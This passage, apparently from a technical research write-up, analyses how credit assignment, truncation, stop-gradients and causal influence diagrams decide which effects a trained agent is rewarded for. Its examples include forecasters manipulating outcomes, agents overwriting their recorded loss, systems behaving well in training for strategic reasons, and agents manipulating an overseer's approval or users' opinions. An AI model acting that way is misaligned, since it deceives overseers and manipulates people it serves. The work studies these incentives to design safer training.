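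It might seem that λ = 0 gives a one-day window in the daily choice. Whether it does depends on the critic. Let c be the share of the 10 that the critic includes in its estimate after a gift. Today's residual then credits giving with 10γc. Tomorrow the whole 10 arrives, which is 10(1 − c) more than the critic estimated, and this surplus counts with weight γλ. Giving therefore beats taking by

10γ[c + λ(1 − c)] − 1

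At γ = 0.9, this gives:

| λ | Critic misses the gift (c = 0) | Critic includes half (c = 0.5) | Critic includes all of it (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 3.95 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.75 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

λ doesn't affect which rewards get credit if the critic is accurate. But if the critic's input doesn't show whether the agent gave yesterday, λ acts as a second discount factor, and training favors giving only if 10γλ is greater than 1. So the critic's input also helps determine how far ahead rewards get credit, even if the reward, the environment and the policy stay the same.

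This agrees with Schulman and colleagues' general result that a γ below 1 biases the update even if the critic is accurate, while a λ below 1 biases it only if the critic is inaccurate. In their experiments, λ = 0 performed poorly because the critics were not accurate enough. On a simple pole-balancing task, the best values of λ were between 0.92 and 0.99.

They also update the policy before they update the critic on the same data. In the extreme case, a critic that had already fitted those rewards perfectly would make every residual zero, and no action would get any credit.

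### Where a rollout is cut

Trainers collect experience in stretches called rollouts, which often end before the episode does. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual practice of running the environment for a fixed number of steps, regardless of the task's length, to save computation and memory. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), for example, hide-and-seek episodes lasted 240 steps, but the trainers cut the data into windows of 160.

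When the data stop in mid-episode, actions before the cut can still get credit for what comes after it, because the standard procedure adds the critic's value for the last state, and that value reflects what usually happens afterwards.

Suppose the designers of the daily choice cut every rollout after one day and bootstrap from the critic. The update for today's action then uses today's reward plus γ times the critic's estimate for tomorrow. If the untrained critic outputs zero everywhere, only today's reward counts, and training favours taking. But the critic also trains on each new day's reward, which is 10 higher after a gift. At γ = 0.9, training starts to favour giving once the critic has learned just over 11 per cent of that difference. Tomorrow's actual reward never enters the update for today's action. It trains the critic, whose estimates then credit later gifts.

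The critic here resembles Carlsmith's overseer who forecasts how many coins an action will bring in, except that training keeps comparing the critic's forecasts with later rewards. If a thief started stealing every gift overnight, the critic's estimates would fall, and after a delay giving would no longer receive credit.

### Termination and truncation

The reason the data end determines whether the trainer adds the critic's value estimate there. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning environments, separates two cases. *Termination* means the task has reached a final state and no more rewards will come, so the value of the next state is zero. *Truncation* means time ran out on a task that could have continued, so the trainer uses the critic's estimate for the last state reached. If a racing episode terminates after a set number of laps,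 the agent should optimise for exactly those laps. If the episode is only truncated there, training gives the agent an incentive to drive as if the race were continuing.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) tested both treatments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that gets rewards for moving forward. In one experiment, the 300-step time limit counted as a real ending, and the agent received the remaining time as an input. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end. The dive gained distance, and the fall lost it no future reward because the episode was about to end anyway.

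With bootstrapping at the time limit instead, the agent learned to keep hopping. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Each training episode ended before the later consequences of its hops, but the critic could estimate them from what had followed similar states in other episodes. In another task, an agent trained for 50 steps at a time to push a cube to a target reached many targets in succession in 1,000-step tests, and did far better than an agent trained without bootstrapping at the limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, and notes that researchers often leave this choice undocumented.

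If the time limit counts as an ending but the agent can't see the clock, the same state is sometimes followed by more rewards and sometimes by nothing, so the critic learns a rough average. Pardo and colleagues show this in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one, where each move subtracts 1 from the reward and an episode lasts three steps. An agent that could see the clock went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed put. An agent that couldn't see it always set off for the nearest goal, even when it had no chance of arriving, because values learned close to the goals had spread to squares that were too far away. With bootstrapping at the limit, the agent headed for the 50 from everywhere.

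When a trajectory is cut short, the critic's value estimate replaces the rewards after the cut, so errors in the critic can bias the update. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) proves that one version of GAE, cut at a fixed horizon, stays unbiased if it uses the policy's true values. Learned critics are less accurate, and Song, Jin and colleagues (2023) report in *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* that cutting trajectories short causes a large bias in practice. The bias is worst for actions near the cut. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the critic's value at the cut has a weight of 0.99 for the last action before it and about 0.05 for an action fifty steps earlier. Song and colleagues therefore used only part of the estimates from each rollout and got better results in their experiments.

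*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, updating them on responses they haven't finished writing. The next state doesn't exist yet, so the method assumes its value equals the critic's value for the last existing state.

To keep rewards after a boundary out of the update, designers have to remove the critic's value at that boundary. The policy-gradient version of MONA in Farquhar and colleagues splits each rollout into one-step sub-episodes before the update. This limits the reward window to one step only if the software treats the end of each sub-episode as a termination. If the software treats it as a truncation, it adds γV(sₜ₊₁) to each reward, so the critic's estimate of later rewards enters the update.

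The bookkeeping is easy to get wrong because one buffer stores many episodes end to end. *rl-triton* (2026) describes a library for fast credit calculations that treats terminations, truncations and rollouts that stop mid-episode as separate cases. After a truncation, the next value in the buffer belongs to the start of a different episode, so the library needs a separately supplied value for the state where the old episode stopped.

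## What a stop-gradient removes

An action can raise a score in more than one way. For example, a forecaster can score better by reporting a more accurate probability or by making the event easier to predict. Both effects change the same score, so no choice of episode length or discount factor can separate them. A stop-gradient can separate them, provided the trainer computes the update by differentiating the score.

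### An instruction to the software

Training software records each calculation on the way from the parameters to the loss. It then works backwards through the record, multiplying rates of change together to get the gradient. A stop-gradient, written ⊥, tells the software to pass a value forward unchanged and treat it as a constant on the way back:

⊥x = x, but ∇(⊥x) = 0

At x = 3, the product x · x is 9 and its gradient is 6, because each factor contributes 3. The product x · ⊥x, where ⊥ marks a stop-gradient, is also 9, but the software computes a gradient of 3. If x rises to 3.01, both products rise to 9.0601, so the real slope is about 6 in both cases.

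A function's values determine its slope, so no ordinary function can always return its input, as ⊥ does, and have a slope of 0. Its slope would be 1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls ⊥ a notational convention. The symbol stands for the functions `stop_gradient` in TensorFlow and `detach` in PyTorch.

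Two programs that differ only in a stop-gradient give the same outputs and loss until the first update, so a designer has to read the code or check the gradients to find the difference.

### A forecast that changes the event

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability p that a concert will sell out. A high forecast makes people hurry to buy tickets, so the concert then sells out with probability

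f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The score is −(y − p)², where y is 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

S(p, q) = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The forecaster's expected loss is (p − q)² from inaccuracy plus q(1 − q) from the event's uncertainty. The uncertainty term is largest at q = 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

With a stop-gradient on f(p), the trainer treats the probability of a sell-out as fixed and differentiates only through the report. The gradient is then 2(f(p) − p), which equals 0.4 − 0.8p. Without the stop-gradient, the report's effect on ticket sales adds 0.6(2p − 1), which brings the gradient to 0.4p − 0.2.

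| Report p | Chance of a sell-out f(p) | Expected score | Gradient with the stop-gradient | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.200 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | −0.248 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | −0.248 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.200 | −0.40 | +0.20 |

With the stop-gradient, the report settles at 0.5, where it is accurate and has an expected score of −0.25. With the full gradient, 0.5 is the report with the lowest expected score, and any small deviation from it grows until the report reaches 0 or 1. A report of 1 is wrong by 0.2, which lowers the expected score by 0.04, but it makes the event more predictable, which reduces the penalty for uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16, so the expected score rises to −0.20.

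Both cases have the same scored window, with one score for one report. The stop-gradient changes which of the report's effects on that score receive credit.

### When nobody knows the formula

A trainer rarely has a formula for f. In ordinary supervised training, the forecaster publishes p, the trainer records the outcome y, and the software differentiates −(y − p)² to get 2(y − p). Because y is a recorded number, the software can't differentiate through the report's effect on ticket sales. Averaged over outcomes, the update is 2(f(p) − p), the same as with the stop-gradient, even if nobody writes ⊥ in the code.

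Training with policy gradients restores the incentive that the stop-gradient removed. Suppose the forecaster is equally likely to report 0.5 or 1. A report of 0.5 always scores −0.25. A report of 1 scores 0 when the concert sells out, which happens 80 per cent of the time, and −1 otherwise, so it averages −0.20. The policy-gradient update therefore makes reports of 1 more likely, without differentiating f. Adding a stop-gradient to the score wouldn't prevent this, because the score is already a constant in the update.

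*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) lists other ways to undo the stop-gradient's effect. A learner could estimate the average score of each possible report from experience and choose the report with the highest. An outer loop that searches over learning algorithms and keeps the one with the lowest total loss would also favour exploiting f. Selection among Carlsmith's StarCraft agents could similarly reward behaviour that their gradient updates did not reinforce.

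The post also mentions a way to keep the cut with policy gradients, borrowed from a method called decoupled approval. In the concert example, the trainer draws two reports independently, publishes one, and scores the other against the outcome, so the scored report can't have influenced sales. If the forecaster still uses 0.5 and 1 equally often, the concert sells out 65 per cent of the time on average. A scored report of 1 then averages −0.35 and a scored report of 0.5 averages −0.25, so the update now favours 0.5.

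Some researchers want the full gradient because it leads to a lower loss. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) first fit a model of how predictions change the data, then optimise through that model. The gradient then includes the effect of predictions on the data, which training on recorded outcomes leaves out.

### Stable and optimal predictions

The two end points of the concert example have names. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. For the forecaster, their definitions become:

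- A report p* is *performatively stable* if it has the highest expected score when the probability stays at f(p*), so p* maximises S(p, f(p*)).
- A report p* is *performatively optimal* if it has the highest expected score when the probability responds to the report, so p* maximises S(p, f(p)).

In the concert example, 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal.

The squared-error score and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both *strictly proper*, meaning that if a report can't influence the event, only the true probability gets the highest expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper score, a report is stable exactly when p = f(p), that is, when it's still accurate after publication.

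Optimal reports usually aren't accurate. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that when the reported probability of heads is p, the true probability is 0.6 + 0.2(p − 0.5). The stable report is 0.625, which matches the true probability it produces. The optimal report is about 0.667, but it produces a true probability of only 0.633. In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear functions f and found an average distance of 0.10 between the optimal report and the true distribution. These are toy environments, so the number is weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

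If an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence on it has a known limit, some scoring rules can make the error in the optimal report as small as one likes. But these rules make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Officials could instead ask for two forecasts of Covid cases, one with social distancing and one without, so that neither probability depends on how the officials react. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that ordinary proper scoring rules can still reward false reports, because the forecasts influence which policy the officials choose and therefore which of the two forecasts they can check.

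### When training reaches the stable point

Whether training reaches a stable point depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event's probability. Let f(p) be that probability when the forecast is p. Treutlein and Hudson show that for a smooth two-outcome score, small stop-gradient updates that start near a stable point converge to it if the slope of f there is below 1. Complete retraining, which replaces p with f(p) each time, converges only if the slope is between −1 and 1. If the slope is −2, raising the forecast lowers the event's probability by twice as much, so retraining overshoots by more each time, but small updates still converge.

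Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version for retraining. The loss has to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some amount γ everywhere, and its gradient must change at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change. Retraining then converges to a single stable point if the data shift by less than γ/β per unit change in the parameters. Without these conditions it can fail. For example, if an event happens only when the forecast is below one half, no stable point exists, and retraining moves the forecast back and forth between 1 and 0 forever.

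The stable point can still have a high loss. Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on its distance from the optimum, but in the concert example that limit is 1.2, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Miller and colleagues construct cases where retraining converges to the point with the highest loss. For squared error and a straight-line f, this can happen when the slope is between 0.5 and 1, a range that includes the concert example's slope of 0.6.

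They conclude that learners should anticipate their influence on the data, while Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable predictions because such predictions are honest. The better choice depends on how the predictions will be used. Someone deciding whether to queue for tickets needs the real probability of a sell-out, and a forecaster that always reports 0 or 1 doesn't provide it, even if it scores well.

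An accurate forecast can still do harm. In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors react to the forecast. A forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would be accurate. If the AI is trained with a stop-gradient and small steps, its forecast drifts down to 10 per cent when it starts just below 60, and up to 90 when it starts just above. Training never rewards the AI for causing a run, but whether a run becomes likely depends on the initial forecast.

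### A target that moves with the estimate

The critics described earlier rely on a stop-gradient too. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate V(sₜ) towards the target rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), which contains another estimate by the same critic. The usual loss treats the target as a constant:

(rₜ + γ⊥V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))²

Sutton and Barto's textbook calls this a *semi-gradient* method, because it leaves out part of the gradient. One of its examples shows what goes wrong when the software differentiates the target as well. State A leads to B or C with equal probability and no reward. B gives a reward of 1, and C gives 0. Without discounting, the correct values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Even with these values, the step out of A always produces an error of 0.5 or −0.5, so the squared errors add up to 0.25 per episode.

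The full gradient halves that loss by changing B's value to 0.75 and C's to 0.25. This reduces the error on the step out of A but makes both estimates wrong. Like the forecaster that reports 0 or 1, the critic has lowered its loss by changing the target its estimates are compared with.

This stop-gradient doesn't shorten the scored window of the policy that uses the critic. Training still uses the numerical value of V(sₜ₊₁), which can give an action credit for later rewards, as in the example of the daily choice with one-day rollouts. A stop-gradient in the code is therefore not evidence that training is myopic.

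### Learners that anticipate each other

Treutlein and Hudson also describe the forecaster's problem as a game. One player chooses the report p to maximise S(p, q), and the other chooses q to match f(p). Stable reports are the equilibria of this game, where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. A *naive learner* follows the gradient of its own payoff and treats the other player's current choice as fixed. If the other player always keeps q equal to f(p), the naive learner's update is the stop-gradient update.

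Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), a method by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, also differentiates through the other player's next learning step. Suppose that in each step the other player moves q a fraction α of the way towards f(p). A LOLA learner in the concert example then maximises S(p, q + α(f(p) − q)). If q already equals f(p), the gradient is

2(f(p) − p) + 0.6α(2p − 1) = (0.8 − 1.2α)(0.5 − p)

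This is the stop-gradient update at α = 0 and the full gradient at α = 1. The LOLA learner's report still moves towards 0.5 if the other player learns more slowly than α = 2/3, but moves towards 0 or 1 if the other player learns faster.

Influencing another learner isn't always harmful. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose again and again whether to cooperate, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA learners came to reward each other's cooperation, while naive learners mostly ended up defecting.

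### Partial agency

Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) treats stop-gradients as one case of a more general pattern, in which a system optimises through some channels of influence and ignores others. In his main example, a learner's belief doesn't match reality, and we want the learner to change the belief, even though changing reality would also remove the mismatch.

Demski argues that supervised learning has this property by default. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made a later question much easier. The gain on the later question would strengthen the parts of the network that answered it, not the parts that made it easier. Other parts could benefit from the easier question without giving a worse answer to the earlier one, and they would gradually displace the manipulative parts. He admits that manipulation could survive if the same parts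 did both jobs, but he considers this fragile.

One reader attributed the effect to the standard assumption that training examples are independent. Demski replied that it also appears in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that doesn't make this assumption, where a hypothesis gains weight by predicting well, whether or not it influenced the data. Hypotheses that merely benefit from manipulation can therefore end up with more weight than the one that carries it out.

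Wei Dai objected in the comments that a network might still manipulate the current question. It could learn a goal about the stored value of its loss or of the correct answer, and overwrite that value once it could. Another commenter doubted that training would produce such a complicated goal. Demski agreed with Dai that ignoring later questions is a weaker property than changing only one's beliefs.

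The forecaster examples support that distinction. A forecaster trained with policy gradients learns to manipulate the current event, even though it gets no credit for anything after the current score. With supervised updates, it gets no credit for manipulating the current event either. If it overwrote the recorded answer y with its own report p, 2(y − p) would be zero, so the update would neither reinforce nor correct the tampering.

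A different objection is that a system with unrestricted goals may be simpler than one that ignores some channels, so training may produce it first. Such a system could also behave well in training for strategic reasons. Demski answered that if training penalises manipulation, manipulators should lose in the long run. This answer applies to systems that manipulate during training, but not to systems that wait until training is over.

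A follow-up, *IID vs Myopia*, defines myopia by how much each reward should count toward each decision. What counts might be only the decision's own reward or every reward in its episode. Demski notes that this definition doesn't seem to cover stop-gradients. The concert example shows why, since the same single reward counts for both versions of the forecaster, and they differ only in the path by which the report may raise it. *Partial Agency* suggests that causal diagrams might describe such cases better.

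## Drawing the scored window as a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram can show how the two concert forecasters differ. It is a graph in which arrows stand for causal links, some nodes stand for choices, and others stand for the scores those choices are meant to raise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which parts of the environment a trained system would benefit from influencing.

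### Nodes, links and control incentives

Every node is a variable, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. The nodes come in three kinds:

- A *chance node* is a variable that follows from its causes, possibly with some randomness, such as ticket sales.
- A *decision node* is a variable whose value the agent chooses, such as the forecaster's report.
- A *utility node* is a number that the agent's decisions should raise, such as the score. If there are several, the agent maximises their expected sum.

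An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. All other arrows show causal influence. To apply this to training, we draw the rewards in the scored window as the utility nodes.

In the concert example, one arrow runs from the report to the score. Another runs from the report to ticket sales, and a third from ticket sales to the score. Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* to capture whether the forecaster gains by influencing sales. Start from an optimal policy, and change only the variable X, giving it the value it would have had under some other decision d. The agent has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected utility given what the agent observes:

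E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

The optimal reports for the concert are 0 and 1, each with an expected score of −0.20. If the forecaster reported either one but sales behaved as they would after a report of 0.5, its expected score would be −0.50. So the forecaster has a control incentive on sales.

Without the arrow from the report to sales, sales would be the same whatever the report, and the two sides would be equal. The stop-gradient update treats that arrow as missing, so its diagram leaves it out. Such a diagram shows what training takes into account, and it can omit causal effects that exist in the world.

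Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. For example, suppose a recommender earns reward for clicks. The user's original opinions affect clicks, but the recommended posts can't change them, so there is no control incentive on them. The opinions the user holds after reading the posts lie on a path from posts to clicks, so the diagram allows a control incentive on those.

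A path in the graph allows an incentive but doesn't guarantee one. Some choice of probabilities and rewards would produce the incentive, but the actual ones may not, and the graph doesn't show how strong it would be. If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities and rewards.

### Three commands

Consider a coding agent that runs three commands. S₀ is the state of its files at the start. The agent reads S₀ and chooses a command A₁, which produces a new state S₁. A program then computes a reward R₁ from S₁, such as the number of tests that pass. The agent reads S₁, chooses A₂, and continues in the same way until R₃. The arrows are:

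- between states, S₀ → S₁ → S₂ → S₃
- from commands to states, A₁ → S₁, A₂ → S₂ and A₃ → S₃
- from states to rewards, S₁ → R₁, S₂ → R₂ and S₃ → R₃
- information links, S₀ → A₁, S₁ → A₂ and S₂ → A₃

The path test covers only one decision, so to analyse A₁ we need to deal with A₂ and A₃. Everitt and colleagues point to an existing method, which fills in a policy for the later decisions. A₂ and A₃ then become chance nodes that respond to the files. Rewards outside A₁'s window also become chance nodes. The path test gives these results:

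| Window for A₁ | Utility nodes | A₁ can have a control incentive on | No control incentive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | R₁ | S₁, R₁ | A₂, S₂, R₂, A₃, S₃, R₃ |
| Two steps | R₁, R₂ | S₁, R₁, A₂, S₂, R₂ | A₃, S₃, R₃ |
| Three steps | R₁, R₂, R₃ | S₁, R₁, A₂, S₂, R₂, A₃, S₃, R₃ | none of these |

The agent's own later commands appear in the table because of paths such as A₁ → S₁ → A₂ → S₂ → R₂. With a window of two steps, the first command can raise R₂ by changing what the agent does next, for example by leaving a note in a file. With a window of one step, leaving the note receives credit only if it raises R₁.

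S₁ contains every file, so an incentive on S₁ doesn't imply an incentive on each file. If we draw the note as a separate node and the tests never read it, no path leads from the note to R₁, so a one-step window gives the agent no incentive to write it.

The daily choice between taking 1 and giving 10 shows that a path can exist without an incentive. If tomorrow's agent sees today's gift, a path runs from the gift through tomorrow's choice to the reward on the day after tomorrow. But taking earns tomorrow's agent an extra 1 with or without a gift, so its best choice doesn't depend on the gift. If tomorrow's agent ignores the gift, today's agent gains nothing on the day after tomorrow by giving.

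### The theorem in the MONA paper

Farquhar and colleagues use the path test in their paper on MONA, the method that combines a one-step window with an overseer's approval. Their Theorem 3.1 compares what two agents have an incentive to control when they take action aᵢ:

- With MONA, the agent has a control incentive on the state sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval at step i, and on no later states or rewards.
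- With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a control incentive on all the states and rewards from step i to the end of the episode.

In the proof, ordinary reinforcement learning has a path from aᵢ through the states to every later reward. Under MONA, later rewards are not utility nodes for aᵢ and have no utility nodes downstream, so the paths to them create no incentive.

The proof treats sᵢ as the state that action aᵢ produces, like S₁ in the coding example. But the formulas for the training objective in the same paper use sᵢ for the state in which the agent acts, and compute the reward from that state and the action. Under that reading, the action can't influence sᵢ because it comes afterward, and the reward doesn't depend on the next state. The agent then has a control incentive only on the immediate reward and the approval.

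So to apply the theorem, designers need to know when their software computes the reward. If a program runs the tests after each command, the one-step window includes the command's effect on the files those tests read. If an overseer scores the command before it runs, the window includes the overseer's judgement but not the command's effects on the files.

The theorem also leaves the approval open to manipulation, because an agent can have an incentive to make a human overseer believe that an action will turn out well. The paper acknowledges that an agent with no incentive to control later states could still set up a later exploit by accident.

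### One agent per time step

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single diagram can cover all three commands, with one agent that makes three decisions and has R₁, R₂ and R₃ as its utilities. A₂ can't affect R₁, so including R₁ in the agent's utilities doesn't change the best choice of A₂. Discounting fits too, because R₂ and R₃ are weighted in the same ratio at both decisions, by γ and γ² at A₁ and by 1 and γ at A₂.

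A one-step window doesn't fit because the agent's utilities apply to all its decisions, and R₂ must be a utility for A₂ but not for A₁. If R₂ is included, the path A₁ → S₁ → S₂ → R₂ gives the first command an incentive that training doesn't provide. Leaving it out means the second command has no score to raise. A two-step window leads to the same conflict over R₃, which should be a utility for A₂ but not for A₁.

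The MONA proof avoids this by applying the test to each action separately. We can also treat each time step as a separate agent with its own utilities, which gives a *multi-agent influence diagram*. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) studies these diagrams. The usual prediction for such a diagram is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its expected utility by changing only its own policy. If two agents count the same reward, as with a two-step window, we can draw a copy of it for each agent.

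We can check this approach on three days of the daily choice. With same-day windows, each day's agent earns 1 more by taking, whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for all three to take, for a total of 3. A single agent that counted all three rewards would give on the first two days and take on the third, for a total of 21. Policy-gradient updates on same-day rewards favour taking every day, which matches the diagram with one agent per day rather than the single-agent diagram.

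With longer windows, an agent's best choice can depend on how the next agent will choose. A *mechanised causal graph* shows this by adding a node for the rule behind each variable. For a decision, this is the decision rule, which gives the probability of each choice given what the agent sees, and for any other variable, it is how the variable depends on its causes. An arrow from one rule to a decision rule means changing the rule at the arrow's start can change which decision is best.

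In the coding example with two-step windows, an arrow runs from the rule for A₂ to the rule for A₁, because the second command affects R₂. Another runs from the rule for R₃ to the rule for A₂, but none runs directly from the rule for R₃ to the rule for A₁. So if the designers change what R₃ rewards, the first command may change, but only because the second one does. Rewards outside a hard cutoff can therefore still influence an update indirectly. With one-step windows, there is no arrow from the rule for A₂ to the rule for A₁, because A₂ has no effect on R₁.

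### An experiment on the window

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses mechanised graphs to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse learns to go right. If the experimenters mostly put the cheese on the left and let the mouse relearn, it goes left. The mouse's decision rule therefore depends on the rule for placing the cheese.

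By this definition, the process that trains a policy is an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't one once its parameters are frozen, because it no longer adapts. The definition suits an analysis of training incentives, since these also describe how training responds to effects.

To find a scored window using this definition, the designers could change how R₃ depends on the files, train again from the same starting point, and see whether the first command changes. It shouldn't change with one-step windows and a separate decision rule for each step, but it might with two-step windows, unless the designers hold the rule for the second command fixed. Retraining a large model is expensive, and a null result could also mean that the change to R₃ was too small to affect the best command. But the test is practical for simple simulations, and it doesn't rely on the designers' account of where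 the episode ends.

### What the agent remembers

The coding agent sees only the current files. If it also remembered its earlier commands, the diagram would need more information links, such as A₁ → A₂, which would create new paths such as A₁ → A₂ → S₂ → R₂. Memory doesn't add utility nodes, so it can't lengthen the window. The new paths give the first command more ways to affect the scored reward only if the window covers at least two steps.

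The diagrams are harder to solve when the agent forgets. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that most formalisms for decision-making in AI, including influence diagrams, assume *perfect recall*, which means that an agent remembers all its past decisions and observations.

Fox and colleagues give an example where this fails. Bob plays matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. He must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted, and he loses if the two moves disagree. His best choice at each stage depends on how he chooses at the other. If he has to randomise separately at each decision, the game may have no equilibrium.

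Fox and colleagues show that an equilibrium without randomness exists if the arrows between decision rules never form a loop. One-step windows meet this condition when each step has its own decision rule. Later commands can't affect an earlier reward, so no earlier rule depends on a later one, even if the agent forgets things.

### One network behind every action

But steps don't usually have their own decision rules. One network chooses all three commands, so an update for the second also changes parameters that produce the first. A mechanised graph can show this with a single decision-rule node that has arrows to A₁, A₂ and A₃. Fox and colleagues use the same drawing for an *absent-minded* agent, which can't tell whether it has already made a decision, and for agents that move between states using one fixed, memoryless policy.

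Their main example is a driver who passes two exits that look alike. Taking the first exit pays 0, taking the second pays 4, and taking neither pays 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart, so she must leave with the same probability e at each. Her expected payoff is

4e(1 − e) + (1 − e)² = 1 + 2e − 3e²

which is highest at e = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Without randomness she would get at most 1.

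We can train this driver with different windows. Suppose e = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where the e in the exponent is the usual mathematical constant, and suppose each payoff arrives as soon as the trip is decided. If the window for each choice runs to the end of the trip, the average policy-gradient update is proportional to

e(1 − e)(2 − 6e)

and training settles at the best value, 1/3.

With a one-step window, both choices at the first exit have an immediate reward of 0, so the first exit contributes nothing to the average update. At the second exit, leaving gives a reward of 4 and driving on gives 1. The driver reaches that exit with probability 1 − e, so the average update is proportional to 3e(1 − e)², which is always positive, and training pushes e towards 1. The driver learns to leave whenever she sees an exit, so she takes the first one and gets 0.

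No update gave her credit for leaving at the first exit. The habit was useful at the second exit and spread to the first because both choices use the same parameter. A diagram with a separate agent for each exit wouldn't show this, since the agent at the first exit has no reason to prefer either choice. A real network usually receives different inputs at different steps, so it can learn to act differently at each one. How much a habit spreads then depends on how the network generalises, which the diagram doesn't show.

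*Agent Incentives* also allows a single decision node to stand for the choice of a whole policy. If every reward is a utility, the resulting diagram describes a procedure that searches for the policy with the highest total reward, which for the driver is e = 1/3. The diagram doesn't describe training with one-step windows, even though that training adjusts the same parameter in the same environment.

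### When the reward itself learns

A diagram can also mislead if its utility node depends on something that training changes. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, to stop it from manipulating users' opinions. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The user's later opinions therefore no longer affect the reward, so the recommender has no control incentive on them.

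Kenton and colleagues object that the same diagram fits two different systems. If designers train the click model on past behaviour, the data may include users whose opinions had already shifted because of recommendations. A change in how people react to posts would then change the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. The recommender could still adapt to its influence on users, even though the ordinary diagram contains no such path. Everitt and colleagues specify that the predictions must leave out changes caused by earlier posts, but the diagram doesn't show whether the predictions meet this requirement.

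According to Kenton and colleagues, the graphical analysis is reliable only if no arrows run into the rules for variables other than decisions. This condition needs care when the system includes a critic. In their example, an actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic learns to match its ratings to the actual rewards. Together, they learn to bring about states with high rewards. But if we draw only the critic as an agent, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path to its utility, so the system appears to have no incentive to control them.

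Kenton and colleagues' diagram has two agents, an actor and a critic. The critic's rule depends directly on how actions lead to states, and the actor's rule depends on this indirectly, through the critic's rule. If we combine the two into one agent that chooses an action for reward, the path test gives the right answer. So in the coding example with one-step rollouts and bootstrapping from a critic, R₁ can't be the only utility node for A₁. The diagram must also include the critic's estimate of later rewards and the rewards that train it.

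Kenton and colleagues say that a suitable definition of incentives for systems with several agents has yet to be developed. Until then, the practical way to model each time step as having its own agent is to fix the other agents' decision rules and test one decision at a time, with a separate diagram for each.

### Removing a path instead of a reward

Shortening the window removes utility nodes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead keep the reward and remove certain paths to it. They want to protect what they call delicate variables, such as political opinions, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for.

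Leaving a delicate variable out of the reward isn't enough to remove the agent's incentive to influence it. In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, though doing so earns no immediate reward. The reward function doesn't mention the person, but the person's position determines whether the short way is open, so an ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10.

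A *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the delicate variable had developed the way it would have after some default action. Here, the score assumes that the person stays on the path, so the short way is worth nothing. Pushing the person therefore has no benefit, and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent does take the short way.

A one-step window would also prevent the push, because the long way earns 1 immediately and the push earns 0. But if the reward for the long way arrived one step later, both actions would score 0 within the window, and training would not favor the long way. The path-specific objective would still count the later reward and would still give no credit for moving the person.

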